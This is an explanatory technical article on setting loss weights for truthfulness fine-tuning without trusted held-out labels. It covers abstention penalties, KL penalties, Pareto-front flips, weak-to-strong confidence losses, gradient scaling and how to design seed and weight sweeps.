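# How to set loss weights in truthfulness fine-tuning without held-out truth data

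## What loss weights are and why truthfulness data is missing

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a lot of general text. The trainer defines a loss, a number that falls as the model's behaviour gets closer to what the trainer wants, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. Fine-tuning for truthfulness usually involves more than one loss because the trainer has more than one aim, such as reducing false statements and keeping answers as fluent and useful as before. The trainer multiplies one of the losses by a chosen number, the loss weight, and then adds the losses together.

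Suppose a researcher trains the same model five times and changes only that weight. The first model answers every question and is often wrong. The last replies "I don't know" to nearly everything. The three in between are fluent, plausible and different from one another, and the researcher can't tell from the training logs which one is right. The researcher could compare them on questions with trusted answers, but has none, or has only the benchmark that will be used for the final result.

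### The combined loss

The simplest case has two terms:

L = L_main + λ·L_aux

L_main is the main loss, which measures error on the task the trainer is teaching. L_aux is the auxiliary loss, and λ (lambda) is its weight. Each training step uses the gradient of L, the direction in which L changes fastest. This gradient equals the gradient of the main loss plus λ times the gradient of the auxiliary loss, so the auxiliary loss has no effect when λ = 0.

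The weight λ sets how much the main loss can rise in exchange for a lower auxiliary loss. At λ = 0.1, a change to the model that reduces the auxiliary loss by 1 lowers the total loss only if it adds less than 0.1 to the main loss. At λ = 2, the same change lowers the total if it adds less than 2. Raising λ therefore reduces the auxiliary loss and increases the main loss, though not always gradually, since a slight rise can make training jump to a quite different solution.

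Work on truthfulness, and the neighbouring safety work from which it borrows methods, uses four kinds of weight:

- A token loss added to a loss on activations, the internal numbers that a model's layers compute. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, trained a Llama 2 chat model to move its activations toward a direction associated with honest answers, and added an ordinary loss on the output tokens, at a lower weight, to keep the text from degenerating.
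- A KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used one to stop a narrow dataset from spoiling a model's behaviour everywhere, and found that it also hindered learning on an arithmetic task that called for behaviour unlike the original model's.
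- Extra weight on a small set of alignment examples. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), λ multiplies the gradient from a trusted set of 10 to 200 examples, while the user's own task supplies the main loss.
- A penalty for wrong answers, set against "I don't know". He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, describe the common form: a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer.

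A value of λ means little unless you know the losses it balances. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of teaching a model to ignore misleading hints in a prompt. It uses a weight of 1 for the loss on output tokens and 0.0001 for the loss on activations, because even small gradients on activations can change behaviour a great deal. These weights therefore don't rank the losses by importance. Papers also write the weights differently. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses two weights that sum to one. Only their ratio determines where the minimum lies, so weights of 0.9 on the auxiliary loss and 0.1 on the main loss are equivalent to λ = 9.

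The penalty for wrong answers, λ, is also a loss weight, although it sits inside a reward that training raises. The average reward is the share of correct answers minus λ times the share of wrong ones, so its negative has the same form as the combined loss, with wrong answers as the auxiliary term. Unlike the other weights, this λ also sets how likely the model must be to be right before answering is better than abstaining. If that probability is q, answering gives an average reward of q − λ(1 − q) and abstaining gives 0, so answering is better only when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% at λ = 1, 75% at λ = 3 and 90% at λ = 9.

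*TruthRL* (2025) uses λ = 1 and includes two further runs in which abstaining earned −0.5 or +0.5 instead of 0. Only the gaps between the three rewards matter, so those runs correspond to λ = 1/3 and λ = 3. Setting λ to 1/3 produced more false answers, and setting it to 3 produced too much abstention. The λ = 1 run scored best, which is not very surprising because the score's default values match that run's rewards: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Someone running a medical service might well prefer λ = 3. Truth labels, meaning trusted judgements of whether an answer is true, would show what each λ produces, but not how bad a wrong answer is compared with abstaining.

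Raising λ in the formula does not always affect the model, either. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. As He and colleagues showed, when a group contains only two distinct rewards (for instance, when some answers are right and the rest wrong), the division cancels λ exactly. The size of the penalty still has an effect in groups with all three outcomes, but these were rare in the training runs they examined and became rarer as training went on.

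### Truthfulness, honesty and accuracy

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness, which means a system states only what is true, from honesty, which means it states only what it believes. If a system mistakes a plane for a bird and reports a bird, its report is honest but false.

What a language model "believes" is hard to determine, so experiments use a stand-in. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, compares what a model states under pressure with what it states under neutral conditions. Both *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) rely on it. This comparison needs no truth labels because it uses the model's own neutral answer as the reference, but a model that repeats the same misconception in both conditions counts as honest. Evans and colleagues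 warn that if training on such a measure rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, a model could earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

Benchmark accuracy is narrower than either property. It measures how often the model's answers match the answer key on one set of questions, and it depends on the format and on how the scorer treats abstention. A model that declines every question states no falsehoods and contradicts none of its own beliefs, but its accuracy is zero. A researcher who sets λ to maximise one of the three can easily lower another.

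### TruthfulQA

Much of this work measures truthfulness with a single benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. They cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Examples include whether coughing can stop a heart attack and what happens if you smash a mirror. The questions target imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in the human text it was trained on. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested draft questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write the other 380, which they did not test on the model.

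In the main task, the model answers each question with a sentence, and a human judges whether it is true and, separately, whether it is informative. An answer counts as true if it avoids asserting anything false, so "No comment" is a true answer. The informativeness score is meant to catch such answers. The best model of 2021 gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same measures.

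TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, in which the scorer computes the probability that the model assigns to each reference answer and reports the share that falls on the true ones. Other researchers have the model pick one option out of four or five. Since human judging is slow, Lin and colleagues trained an automatic judge, GPT-judge, to label written answers true or false. It agreed with the human verdicts 90 to 96% of the time on models whose answers it had not trained on. A "TruthfulQA score" can therefore be any of several metrics, which need not move together as λ changes. For example, a weight that makes the model abstain more will tend to raise the truth score and lower the informativeness score.

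The answer key is good, but two outside researchers disagreed with 6 to 7% of it in samples of the questions. The paper suggests that some of these disagreements were the researchers' own mistakes. The benchmark has other weaknesses, which matter once people start tuning on it.

### Training, selection and test data

Data plays three roles in this kind of experiment. The optimiser lowers the loss on the training data. The researcher compares the finished models on a selection set and picks one. After the last choice, the researcher runs the chosen model once on the test set and reports that result in the paper.

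A researcher without a selection set cannot choose the weight λ by keeping the model with the lowest training loss L, because L itself depends on λ. The usual auxiliary losses, such as a KL penalty or a squared distance between activations, are never negative, so raising λ never lowers L for a given model. It also never lowers the minimum L that training could reach. If training gets close to that minimum, choosing the smallest L means choosing the smallest weight in the sweep (the set of runs that differ only in the weight), which switches the auxiliary loss off if zero is a candidate. Comparing the runs on the main loss alone also favours the smallest weight, and comparing them on the auxiliary loss alone favours the largest. Computing the same losses on fresh data doesn't solve the problem, so the researcher needs to compare the runs on a measure that isn't built from these losses.

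Researchers vary in how strictly they separate development data from test data, and the separation can differ even within one paper. For harmfulness, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used 100 prompts from one benchmark to choose among saved versions of the model and 40 prompts from another to test the chosen version. For honesty, it used one set of 100 MASK prompts for both steps. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) report checking their methods against true labels many times during development, but they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks until the end.

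### Why truth labels are missing

The most common reason is the cost of checking answers. Lin and colleagues judged all the written answers in their main results themselves. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) used multiple choice to avoid the extra labour of written answers. A sweep multiplies the cost. Six weights with three random seeds each make 18 models, which produce 14,706 answers to the 817 questions. At two minutes an answer, checking them would take about 490 hours. Many of the answers will be near-duplicates, so the true figure is lower, but few projects budget for even a fraction of it. Enough money would solve this problem completely. An automatic judge is cheaper, but its error rate of 4 to 10% may be larger than the difference in truthfulness between models trained with neighbouring weights.

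Spending more on labelling helps less when the labellers share the misconception. For example, Ackerman turned the TruthfulQA question of why matadors wave red capes into a choice between two answers. The true answer is tradition, and the false one is that the colour angers bulls. A labeller who believes the false answer will mark it as true, and hiring nine more people with the same belief only makes the majority vote look more reliable. Money can still solve part of the problem by paying for experts, sources and time, but only if someone suspects an error.

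Mistaken labels also do damage in both training and selection. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones and found that the strong models picked up some of the weaker models' errors. They measured how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels this training recovered. On their language tasks, using the true labels to decide when to stop training, which they call cheating, recovered about 10 percentage points more of that gap than using the weak labels. Loss weights can be chosen in the same way, though the experiment did not test them.

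Ordinary preference data, in which people mark the answer they like better, can't replace truth labels either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on a general set of human preferences, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average. The people who gave the preferences may have liked agreeable answers, so the drop doesn't prove that they held false beliefs.

For some questions, no available person can check the answers. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of very complicated code and then answers questions about it. No human could reliably tell whether the answers are honest or whether the code is safe to run. Evans and colleagues compare this to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. A larger budget would not provide labels for the current experiment, because there is nobody to hire who could do the checking.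 It might fund research into better ways of checking, such as people working with the help of other AI systems, but that might only help later experiments.

The last reason is that the trusted labels that do exist belong to the benchmark the researcher has promised to use for the final test. TruthfulQA is a test set by design, and for their own baselines Lin and colleagues ruled out tuning prompts or hyperparameters on its questions in any way. A loss weight is a hyperparameter, so a researcher who picks λ by its TruthfulQA score has broken that condition. It is easy to do something similar without much thought. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), for example, selected checkpoints for every training method on the in-domain test set.

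A researcher can pay for new questions with sourced answers and reserve the whole benchmark for the final evaluation. Splitting the benchmark is cheaper. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* sets aside a quarter of MASK for all tuning, but it describes the reported score as an average over the entire benchmark, which on a literal reading includes that quarter. The same split of TruthfulQA would leave about 204 questions for selection. With that many questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of roughly 3.4 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between two loss weights could easily be noise.

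## Why a small change in a weight can flip behaviour

Raising λ by 10 or 20% can move a model from answering almost every question to declining almost every one. A gap of two or three points between scores at neighbouring weights may be noise, but this jump is far too large for that. It can come from the range of compromises the model can reach, a threshold on its confidence, a training target that depends on its own answers, or a change of units that the researcher never noticed. More than one of these causes may apply in the same run.

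### The shape of the Pareto front

Let x be the main loss of a finished model and y its auxiliary loss, so that every model is a point (x, y). The Pareto front is the set of achievable points where neither loss can fall without the other rising. The goal of training with weight λ is to reach the achievable point with the smallest x + λy.

Suppose the front is the quarter circle x² + y² = 1 between (0, 1) and (1, 0), where x is the main loss and y is the auxiliary loss. This front is concave because it bulges away from the origin. The total loss, x + λy, is λ at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0). Halfway along the arc, at about (0.71, 0.71), it is 0.71 × (1 + λ), which is more than the lower of the two end values. The same is true at every other point between the ends. Training therefore ends at (0, 1) for any λ below 1 and at (1, 0) for any λ above 1. Moving λ from 0.9 to 1.1 replaces a model trained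 to minimise only the main loss with one trained to minimise only the auxiliary loss, and no value of λ makes a compromise the unique minimum.

If the arc bends the other way, the front is the part of (1 − x)² + (1 − y)² = 1 nearest the origin, which is convex. The total is then smallest at x = 1 − 1/√(1 + λ²) and y = 1 − λ/√(1 + λ²). This point is about (0.26, 0.33) at λ = 0.9 and (0.33, 0.26) at λ = 1.1, so the same change in λ moves each loss by only about 0.07.

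In *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, Degrave and Korshunova (2021) kept the same two losses and optimiser and changed only the model. With one model, they could get any trade-off they wanted by tuning the weight, but with the other, the runs fell into two clusters, each optimising only one of the losses.

They add that researchers rarely plot the two losses against each other and usually look only at the total, which hides the problem. In the quarter-circle example, the lowest total climbs to 1 as λ rises to 1 and then stays there, with a kink but no jump where one model replaces the other. Ziyin and Ueda (2022) proved in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* that, for any network with a finite number of layers, the lowest achievable total changes continuously with the weight, even where the solution behind it jumps. Plotting the two losses separately would show the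 jump.

### A jump in a network of three parameters

A very small network already has a front with both concave and convex stretches. Let it multiply three parameters, a, b and c, and let the product's target be 1. The main loss is (1 − abc)² and the auxiliary loss is a² + b² + c², the usual penalty on large parameters. For a given product the penalty is smallest when the three are equal in size, so call them all s:

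L = (1 − s³)² + 3λs²

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) derives a loss of this form for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. At λ = 0.38, the minimum is at s ≈ 0.81, where the main loss is 0.22. At λ = 0.41, the minimum is at s = 0, where the network has learned nothing and the main loss is 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = s − s⁴ for any non-zero solution. The minimum switches when that solution's total loss equals 1, the total at s = 0, which happens at s³ = 1/2, or λ ≈ 0.397.

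The outcome in this example also depends on the starting point. The solution s = 0 is a local minimum for every positive λ, so a run that starts with s below about 0.1 falls to zero even at λ = 0.1. The non-zero solution remains a local minimum until λ ≈ 0.472, so a run that starts near s = 1 can stay near that solution well past λ = 0.397. Degrave and Korshunova describe the same effect for mixed fronts in general. Each concave stretch divides the possible starting points according to which side they lead to, and a slight change in the weight can move a run to the other side even when its initialisation stays the same.

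The transition also depends on the network's depth. Ziyin and Ueda proved that linear regression has no such transition. As the penalty rises, a linear network with one hidden layer shrinks to zero continuously, while one with two or more hidden layers jumps to zero. They saw the same pattern in nonlinear networks.

Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, looked for jumps in the error of a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 128 units. They raised the penalty in small steps, continuing training from the previous solution each time. The error jumped five times, and at each jump the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three different starting models gave identical curves, and a tenfold higher learning rate did not change where the jumps occurred.

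That is some evidence against the worry about initialisation. But all three runs began with a fully trained network at zero penalty and then increased the penalty, and the toy network also behaves predictably in that direction. A different starting point might have changed the result.

These penalties act on the size of the parameters. The nearest equivalent in fine-tuning is a penalty on the distance from the original model's parameters. Ersoy and colleagues found much the same set of jumps when they measured distance from a point other than zero. A KL penalty acts on output probabilities instead, so the result may not carry over to it.

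### Whether a language model's front is concave

Nobody can plot the front of a real language model. Degrave and Korshunova concede this, since tracing the front is considerably harder than the original training problem. They also state that most practical fronts mix convex and concave stretches, and *PINNverse* (2025), a paper on fitting differential equations with neural networks, makes the same claim, but without a plot this can only be an educated guess.

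Any model that minimises a weighted sum of the losses with positive weights lies on the Pareto front. For the converse, take every achievable pair of losses together with every pair that is worse than an achievable one. If this region is convex, each point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) restates this standard theorem for problems in structural design. Convex losses over a convex set of parameters are enough to make the region convex, but a neural network's losses are not convex in its parameters.

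*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) went further for linear networks that predict several quantities from one shared hidden layer. It covers layers with a single unit or one unit fewer than the number of tasks. With a single unit, weighted sums reach the whole front if you can flip the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. Otherwise, given some technical assumptions, they miss part of it. Hu, Xian and colleagues also trained 100,000 such networks to predict the torques of three robot arms, each with randomly drawn loss weights. The results clustered near the extremes of the front, with none in the balanced middle.

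The paper presents this as a problem for loss weights, but under its theory the problem doesn't arise with only two tasks. The test then always succeeds, because flipping one sign turns a negative correlation into a positive one. This includes the common case of one main loss and one auxiliary loss, but the theory covers only linear networks with squared errors and shared inputs.

Hu and colleagues also note that a wide enough network, even a nonlinear one, can minimise all its tasks at once. The front then shrinks to a single point, which any choice of loss weights will reach. Large language models have plenty of capacity, but that can't remove the conflict between the main task and a KL penalty. The penalty is zero only if the outputs match those of the original model, which has not yet learned the main task.

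Capacity helps with a KL penalty in a different way. If the model could set the probability of each possible answer freely, the front would be convex, because the average reward is linear in those probabilities and the KL penalty is convex in them. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) uses this fact and gives the exact solution for a single choice among a fixed set of options. Each option's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/λ).

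A convex front like this can still be very steep in places. Suppose the original model gives the correct answer to some question 1% of the time, the correct answer earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0:

| KL weight λ | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 adds 4 percentage points, but halving it from 0.3 to 0.15 adds 67. A researcher who tried only 0.3 and 0.15 might well conclude that the front was concave. Jiang and colleagues found milder unevenness in a small language model trained for summary quality and factual faithfulness. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring results was about six times the smallest.

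Degrave and Korshunova would answer that a real network can't set every probability freely, since its answers all share the same parameters. This is true, so the convex case proves nothing about a particular model. But weighted sums have done better in practice than the worst-case theory suggests. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large comparisons in which weighted sums matched or beat optimisers designed for multiple losses. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared a weighted sum with a method that doesn't need convexity, on a small task of reducing bias in a classifier, and the two fronts looked similar. Hu and colleagues accept such findings and call for a theory to explain them. None of this work concerns truthfulness. A flip alone is weak evidence of a concave front, which is only one possible cause.

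Even where a front is concave, the compromise that λ can't reach may not be worth having. On the quarter circle, sending each question to one of the two end models with equal probability gives average losses of (0.5, 0.5), both lower than the (0.71, 0.71) at the arc's midpoint. Hu and colleagues show that this kind of random mixing makes any front convex. The drawback for truthfulness is that half the questions go to each end model, and each end model does well on only one of the aims.

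Mixing turns the quarter circle into the straight line x + y = 1, but λ still can't select a point between the line's ends. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) works through such a line. The minimum is at one end when λ is below 1 and at the other when λ is above 1, and every point ties when λ = 1. To select a point between the ends, the researcher has to set the mixing proportion directly, raise the losses to a power before adding them, or train under a constraint on one of the losses. For example, squaring the losses and minimising x² + λy² on the line gives x = λ/(1 + λ) and y = 1/(1 + λ), so changing λ from 0.9 to 1.1 moves the solution only from (0.47, 0.53) to (0.52, 0.48).

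### Thresholds on confidence

A small change in the penalty λ for wrong answers can flip behaviour even if the front is convex. Answering is better than declining only when the probability q of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Raising λ from 0.9 to 1.1 moves this threshold from 0.474 to 0.524, so every question with q between those two values changes from answered to declined.

For each of these questions, the best policy switches between always answering and never answering. If the model answers with probability p, its average reward is p × [q − λ(1 − q)]. This is linear in p, so the best p is 1 when the bracket is positive and 0 when it is negative, however small the bracket is. For a question with q = 0.5, raising λ from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the bracket from 0.05 to −0.05, so the best p drops from 1 to 0.

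How much the model's overall behaviour changes depends on how many questions lie in the gap. If q were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap would hold 5% of them, or about 41 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which is too few to notice from a few transcripts. But q may not be spread evenly, because its distribution depends on how well the model can tell what it knows.

Suppose a model would answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. If it can tell exactly which 50, q is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. It then answers those 50 and declines the others at any positive λ, so raising λ from 0.9 to 1.1 changes nothing. If it can't tell them apart at all, q is 0.5 for every question, and the same increase takes the model from answering all 100 to answering none. Real models fall somewhere in between. The worse a model is at recognising its own errors, the more questions a small change in λ can switch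 from answered to declined. Changing λ is a poor remedy for such a model, since no value makes it answer only the questions it would get right.

In the second case the front is straight. As the model answers more of the 100 questions, correct and wrong answers increase in a fixed ratio, so the optimum is at one end of the front or the other, depending on λ.

A KL penalty makes the switch more gradual, by an amount that depends on the penalty's weight, λ_KL. Jiang and colleagues' exact solution can be used to calculate the effect for a question with q = 0.5 that the original model answers half the time. If λ_KL = 0.5, raising λ from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers the probability of answering from 52% to 48%. The probability falls from 73% to 27% if λ_KL = 0.05, the value in their language-model experiment, and from 99% to 1% if λ_KL = 0.01. A report of how sensitive a model was to λ is therefore of little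 use unless it also gives λ_KL.

The same increase in λ moves the threshold less when λ is already high. Raising λ from 8.9 to 9.1 moves the threshold only from 0.899 to 0.901, a twenty-fifth as far as raising λ from 0.9 to 1.1 does. Evenly spaced values of λ therefore give thresholds that are close together at the strict end of the scale and far apart at the lenient end. It makes more sense to choose each threshold t first and convert it with λ = t/(1 − t). Thresholds of 60, 70, 80 and 90% correspond to λ = 1.5, 2.33, 4 and 9.

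These calculations describe the behaviour that earns the highest average reward, which the optimiser may not find. He and colleagues showed that GRPO often cancels λ, so a model trained with GRPO could flip at a different value of λ or not at all.

### Targets that depend on the model's own answers

Some auxiliary losses train a model partly on its own predictions. Burns and colleagues designed one for strong models that learn from the labels of weaker ones. Their confidence loss compares the strong model's probabilities with a mixed target:

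target = (1 − λ) × (weak label) + λ × (the student's own hardened prediction)

The student is the strong model. Its hardened prediction is 1 if its probability for an answer is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. The loss is meant to let the student overrule the weak supervisor when it has good reason to. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, training recovered a median of about 25% of the performance gap without this loss and nearly 80% with it.

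Suppose the supervisor has learned the misconception about bulls and the colour red, so it gives the true answer a probability of only 0.2, and suppose the hardening threshold is 0.5. If the student currently gives the true answer a probability above 0.5, its hardened prediction is 1 and the target is 0.2 + 0.8λ, which exceeds 0.5 only when λ is above 0.375. At λ = 0.35 the target is 0.48, so training pulls the student just below the threshold. Its hardened prediction then changes to 0, the target drops to 0.13, and the student is trained to reject the true answer. At λ = 0.40 the target is 0.52, so the student stays just above the threshold and keeps the true answer.

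A student that starts with the false answer has a target of 0.2 × (1 − λ), which is below 0.5 at every λ. Both answers are therefore stable when λ is above 0.375, and the student keeps whichever one it started with. Below 0.375, it always ends up with the supervisor's answer.

The loss preserves mistakes in the same way. If the weak label gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the student starts with the false one, the student keeps its error whenever λ exceeds 0.375. If the weak label gives the true answer a probability w below 0.5, a student that starts with the true answer keeps it only if λ exceeds (0.5 − w)/(1 − w). This threshold is 0.17 for w = 0.4 and 0.44 for w = 0.1. It never exceeds 0.5, so when λ is above 0.5, no weak label can change the student's answer, whether right or wrong.

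Burns and colleagues set λ to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. On this arithmetic, if a student were trained at 0.75 from the first step, the weak labels could change its confidence but not its answers. Burns and colleagues avoided this by raising λ steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training. A schedule that ends at 0.75 passes 0.375 after 10% of training, and one that ends at 0.5 passes it after 15%. Until then, the weak labels can still flip the student's answer in our example. The length of the warm-up may therefore matter as much as the final λ, although papers tend to present the schedule as a minor detail.

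Unlike the calculation, the method Burns and colleagues used resets the hardening threshold in each batch so that exactly half of the examples lie above it. With a threshold of t, the critical weight becomes (t − w)/(1 − w), so for w = 0.2 it is 0.25 at t = 0.4 and 0.625 at t = 0.7. Whether a student keeps a belief about a question can therefore depend on which other questions are in the same batch. Resetting the threshold stops the student from drifting toward one label for everything, and it improved results significantly in a few settings. However, it requires knowing roughly how often each label should occur, so it is practical only for classification with a small number of labels and would not offer this protection for free-form answers.

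If the loss mainly preserves what the student already believes, then the same λ should help where the student starts out mostly right and hurt where it doesn't. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the weight as fixed, usually at 0.5, and the loss helped in some of their comparisons and hurt in others. With GPT-2 as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, the confidence loss raised accuracy on science questions from 77.9 to 82.2%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it lowered accuracy from 65.9 to 62.2%, below the supervisor's 64.9%. With a stronger supervisor, it raised accuracy on BoolQ from 80.9 to 82.5%. These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because the experiment did not record what the student believed about each question before training.

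### Units and the effective weight

The number λ in a configuration file can stay the same while its effect changes a hundredfold. To compare two runs, it helps to look at how hard each loss pulls on the parameters:

effective weight = λ × (norm of the auxiliary gradient) / (norm of the main gradient)

The norm is the length of the gradient vector. Suppose the main gradient has a norm of 2 and the gradient of a KL penalty has a norm of 0.5, both averaged over the tokens of an answer. At λ = 0.1, the effective weight is 0.1 × 0.5/2 = 0.025. The researcher then switches to a training library that sums the KL penalty over tokens but still averages the main loss. For answers of 200 tokens, the penalty's gradient becomes 200 times as long and the effective weight rises to 5. The penalty now dominates training instead of slightly correcting it. To restore the old balance, the researcher would have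 to reduce λ to 0.0005.

Batch size causes the same problem if the code sums one loss over the batch and averages the other. Going from 32 examples to 64 then doubles or halves the effective weight, depending on which loss is summed. If the code averages both, the expected gradients stay the same.

With a summed penalty, the effective weight also depends on answer length. If answers grow from 200 tokens to 400 and the average gradient per token stays the same, the effective weight roughly doubles. In reinforcement learning, answer length also changes on its own during training. A model can usually lower a summed KL penalty by writing less, so a penalty meant to preserve fluency may encourage abstention, because "I don't know" is a very short answer.

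How the code averages the loss also affects how much an abstention counts. In a batch with a 40-token answer and a 4-token "I don't know", the abstention carries 9% of the weight if the code averages over all 44 tokens, but 50% if it averages within each answer first and then across answers. Both conventions are reasonable, but they can produce quite different abstention behaviour from the same data and the same λ.

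The effect of a loss weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. In Jiang and colleagues' solution, the KL weight λ appears only in the ratio of reward to λ, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. In the table above, doubling the rewards would raise the correct answer from 22% to 89% with λ still at 0.3. The scale of the data can matter too. For a linear network with one hidden layer, Ziyin and Ueda showed that the critical penalty weight equals the magnitude of the average product of inputs and labels, so multiplying all the labels by ten makes that weight ten times as large.

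At the start of fine-tuning, the model is identical to the original, so a KL penalty toward the original is at its minimum and its gradient is exactly zero. The effective weight is then zero whatever λ is, and it grows as the model moves away. Comparisons between runs should therefore use the same later point in training. Noise in single-batch gradients also increases their norm, so it is better to average the gradients over many batches before taking the norm.

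The ratio also leaves out direction. If the two gradients are at right angles, raising the effective weight from 0.9 to 1.1 turns the combined gradient by only about 6 degrees. If they point in opposite directions, the combined gradient is a tenth of the main gradient at 0.9, zero at 1, and reversed at 1.1. So when the effective weight is near 1 and the gradients are strongly opposed, a change of units as small as 20% could reverse what the model learns. Computing the angle requires no truth labels and almost no extra work once both gradients are available.

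## Measuring sensitivity, and what published sweeps show

The effective weight and the angle between the gradients describe how the losses influence a model during training. To learn how changing λ affects the finished model's answers, a researcher has to train several models and compare them. Models trained with the same λ can also differ because of their random seeds, so a sweep with one run per weight can't separate the effect of the weight from the effect of the seed.

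### Designing a sweep

Spacing the weights by a constant ratio lets a sweep cover a wide range in few runs. The grid 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 covers a hundredfold range with five values, while 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 covers a fivefold range. A sensible middle value is the λ that gives an effective weight of about 1 partway through training. A run at λ = 0 is also useful because it shows what the main loss does on its own. The penalty for wrong answers is an exception, because evenly spaced confidence thresholds suit it better.

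If the best value lies at the end of the grid, the grid is too short. Kaczér and colleagues added an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training so that the parameters wouldn't have to learn it. They tried five strengths, from 1 to 5, and kept the largest. In their runs on insecure code, incoherent answers fell from 26% at strength 3 to 3% at strength 5. Because the sweep stopped there, it doesn't show whether a higher strength, such as 8, would have worked better or ruined the model.

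After the coarse grid, it helps to test extra loss weights between the neighbouring runs that differ most. If behaviour changes between 0.03 and 0.1, runs at 0.04, 0.055 and 0.075 will help show whether the change is gradual or abrupt.

Each weight needs several seeds, and it helps to reuse the same seeds at every weight so that the runs being compared share their data order and initialisation. The number of seeds depends on how rare an outcome you want to detect. If one seed in five produces a different kind of model, the chance of seeing no such model is 33% with five seeds and 11% with ten. Ten seeds at each of five weights would take 50 runs, and few projects have the compute for that. Running two seeds at every weight, plus eight more at the weight you plan to use and at each of its two neighbours, reduces the total to 34.

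Every run should record the main loss and the unweighted auxiliary loss on the same fixed prompts. Plotting the two losses against each other shows which compromises the models reached, and plotting each against λ shows how sensitive it is to the weight. The first plot doesn't show sensitivity because λ isn't on its axes. Two distant points on it may come from weights of 0.1 and 0.11, or of 0.1 and 10.

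The losses don't show how the model behaves, so the sweep also needs counts of true, false and declined answers. These should come from at least two sets of questions, one close to the training data and one far from it. A researcher without truth labels can still count declined and incoherent answers. They can also count the questions on which models trained with neighbouring values of λ disagree, and compare that with the number on which two seeds at the same λ disagree. If the two counts are similar, that step in λ changed the answers little more than a change of seed would.

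The last measurement is the range of weights over which the conclusion holds. It starts with writing down the conclusion, for example "the auxiliary loss removes a quarter of the false answers and adds at most five points of abstention". The range is then the longest unbroken stretch of weights where that conclusion is true on every question set and for nearly every seed. If it runs from 0.03 to 0.3 on the grid above, it is at least tenfold and could be almost a hundredfold, since the edges lie somewhere between grid points. A conclusion with a tenfold range will still hold if answer length or batch size doubles, but one that holds at a single grid point may not.

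### Seeds that disagree

In a made-up example, five seeds at one weight λ score 61, 63, 60, 62 and 64% on a truthfulness test, and five seeds at the next weight score 48, 70, 66, 45 and 71%. The means are 62% and 60%, so λ would appear to hardly matter if a paper reported only the means. A significance test wouldn't find a difference between the means either, since the gap of 2 points has a standard error of 5.6 points.

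But none of the models at the second weight scores within 5 points of 60. Three score between 66 and 71, and the other two score 45 and 48, so this weight yields two kinds of model. The standard deviation rises from 1.6 points at the first weight to 12.5 at the second, but it can't distinguish two clusters from one wide spread. Listing every score can, and that is easy with five seeds.

The next step is to read answers from a high-scoring run and a low-scoring one. If the low-scoring models give garbled answers to many questions, the researcher could spot and discard them without truth labels, and keep a model that scores around 69%. If the researcher needs truth labels to tell the two kinds apart, the first weight is safer, because on these numbers a single run at the second weight has a 40% chance of scoring below 50%. Keeping the seed that scores best on the test set would inflate the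 reported score.

### A single number for sensitivity

The intraclass correlation is a standard statistic that estimates how much of the variation between runs comes from the weight and how much from the seed. Let n be the number of seeds per weight, B the variance of the mean scores at the different weights, and W the average variance between seeds at the same weight. Even if λ had no effect, the means would vary by about W/n, so the formula subtracts that amount:

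share due to the weight = (B − W/n) / (B − W/n + W)

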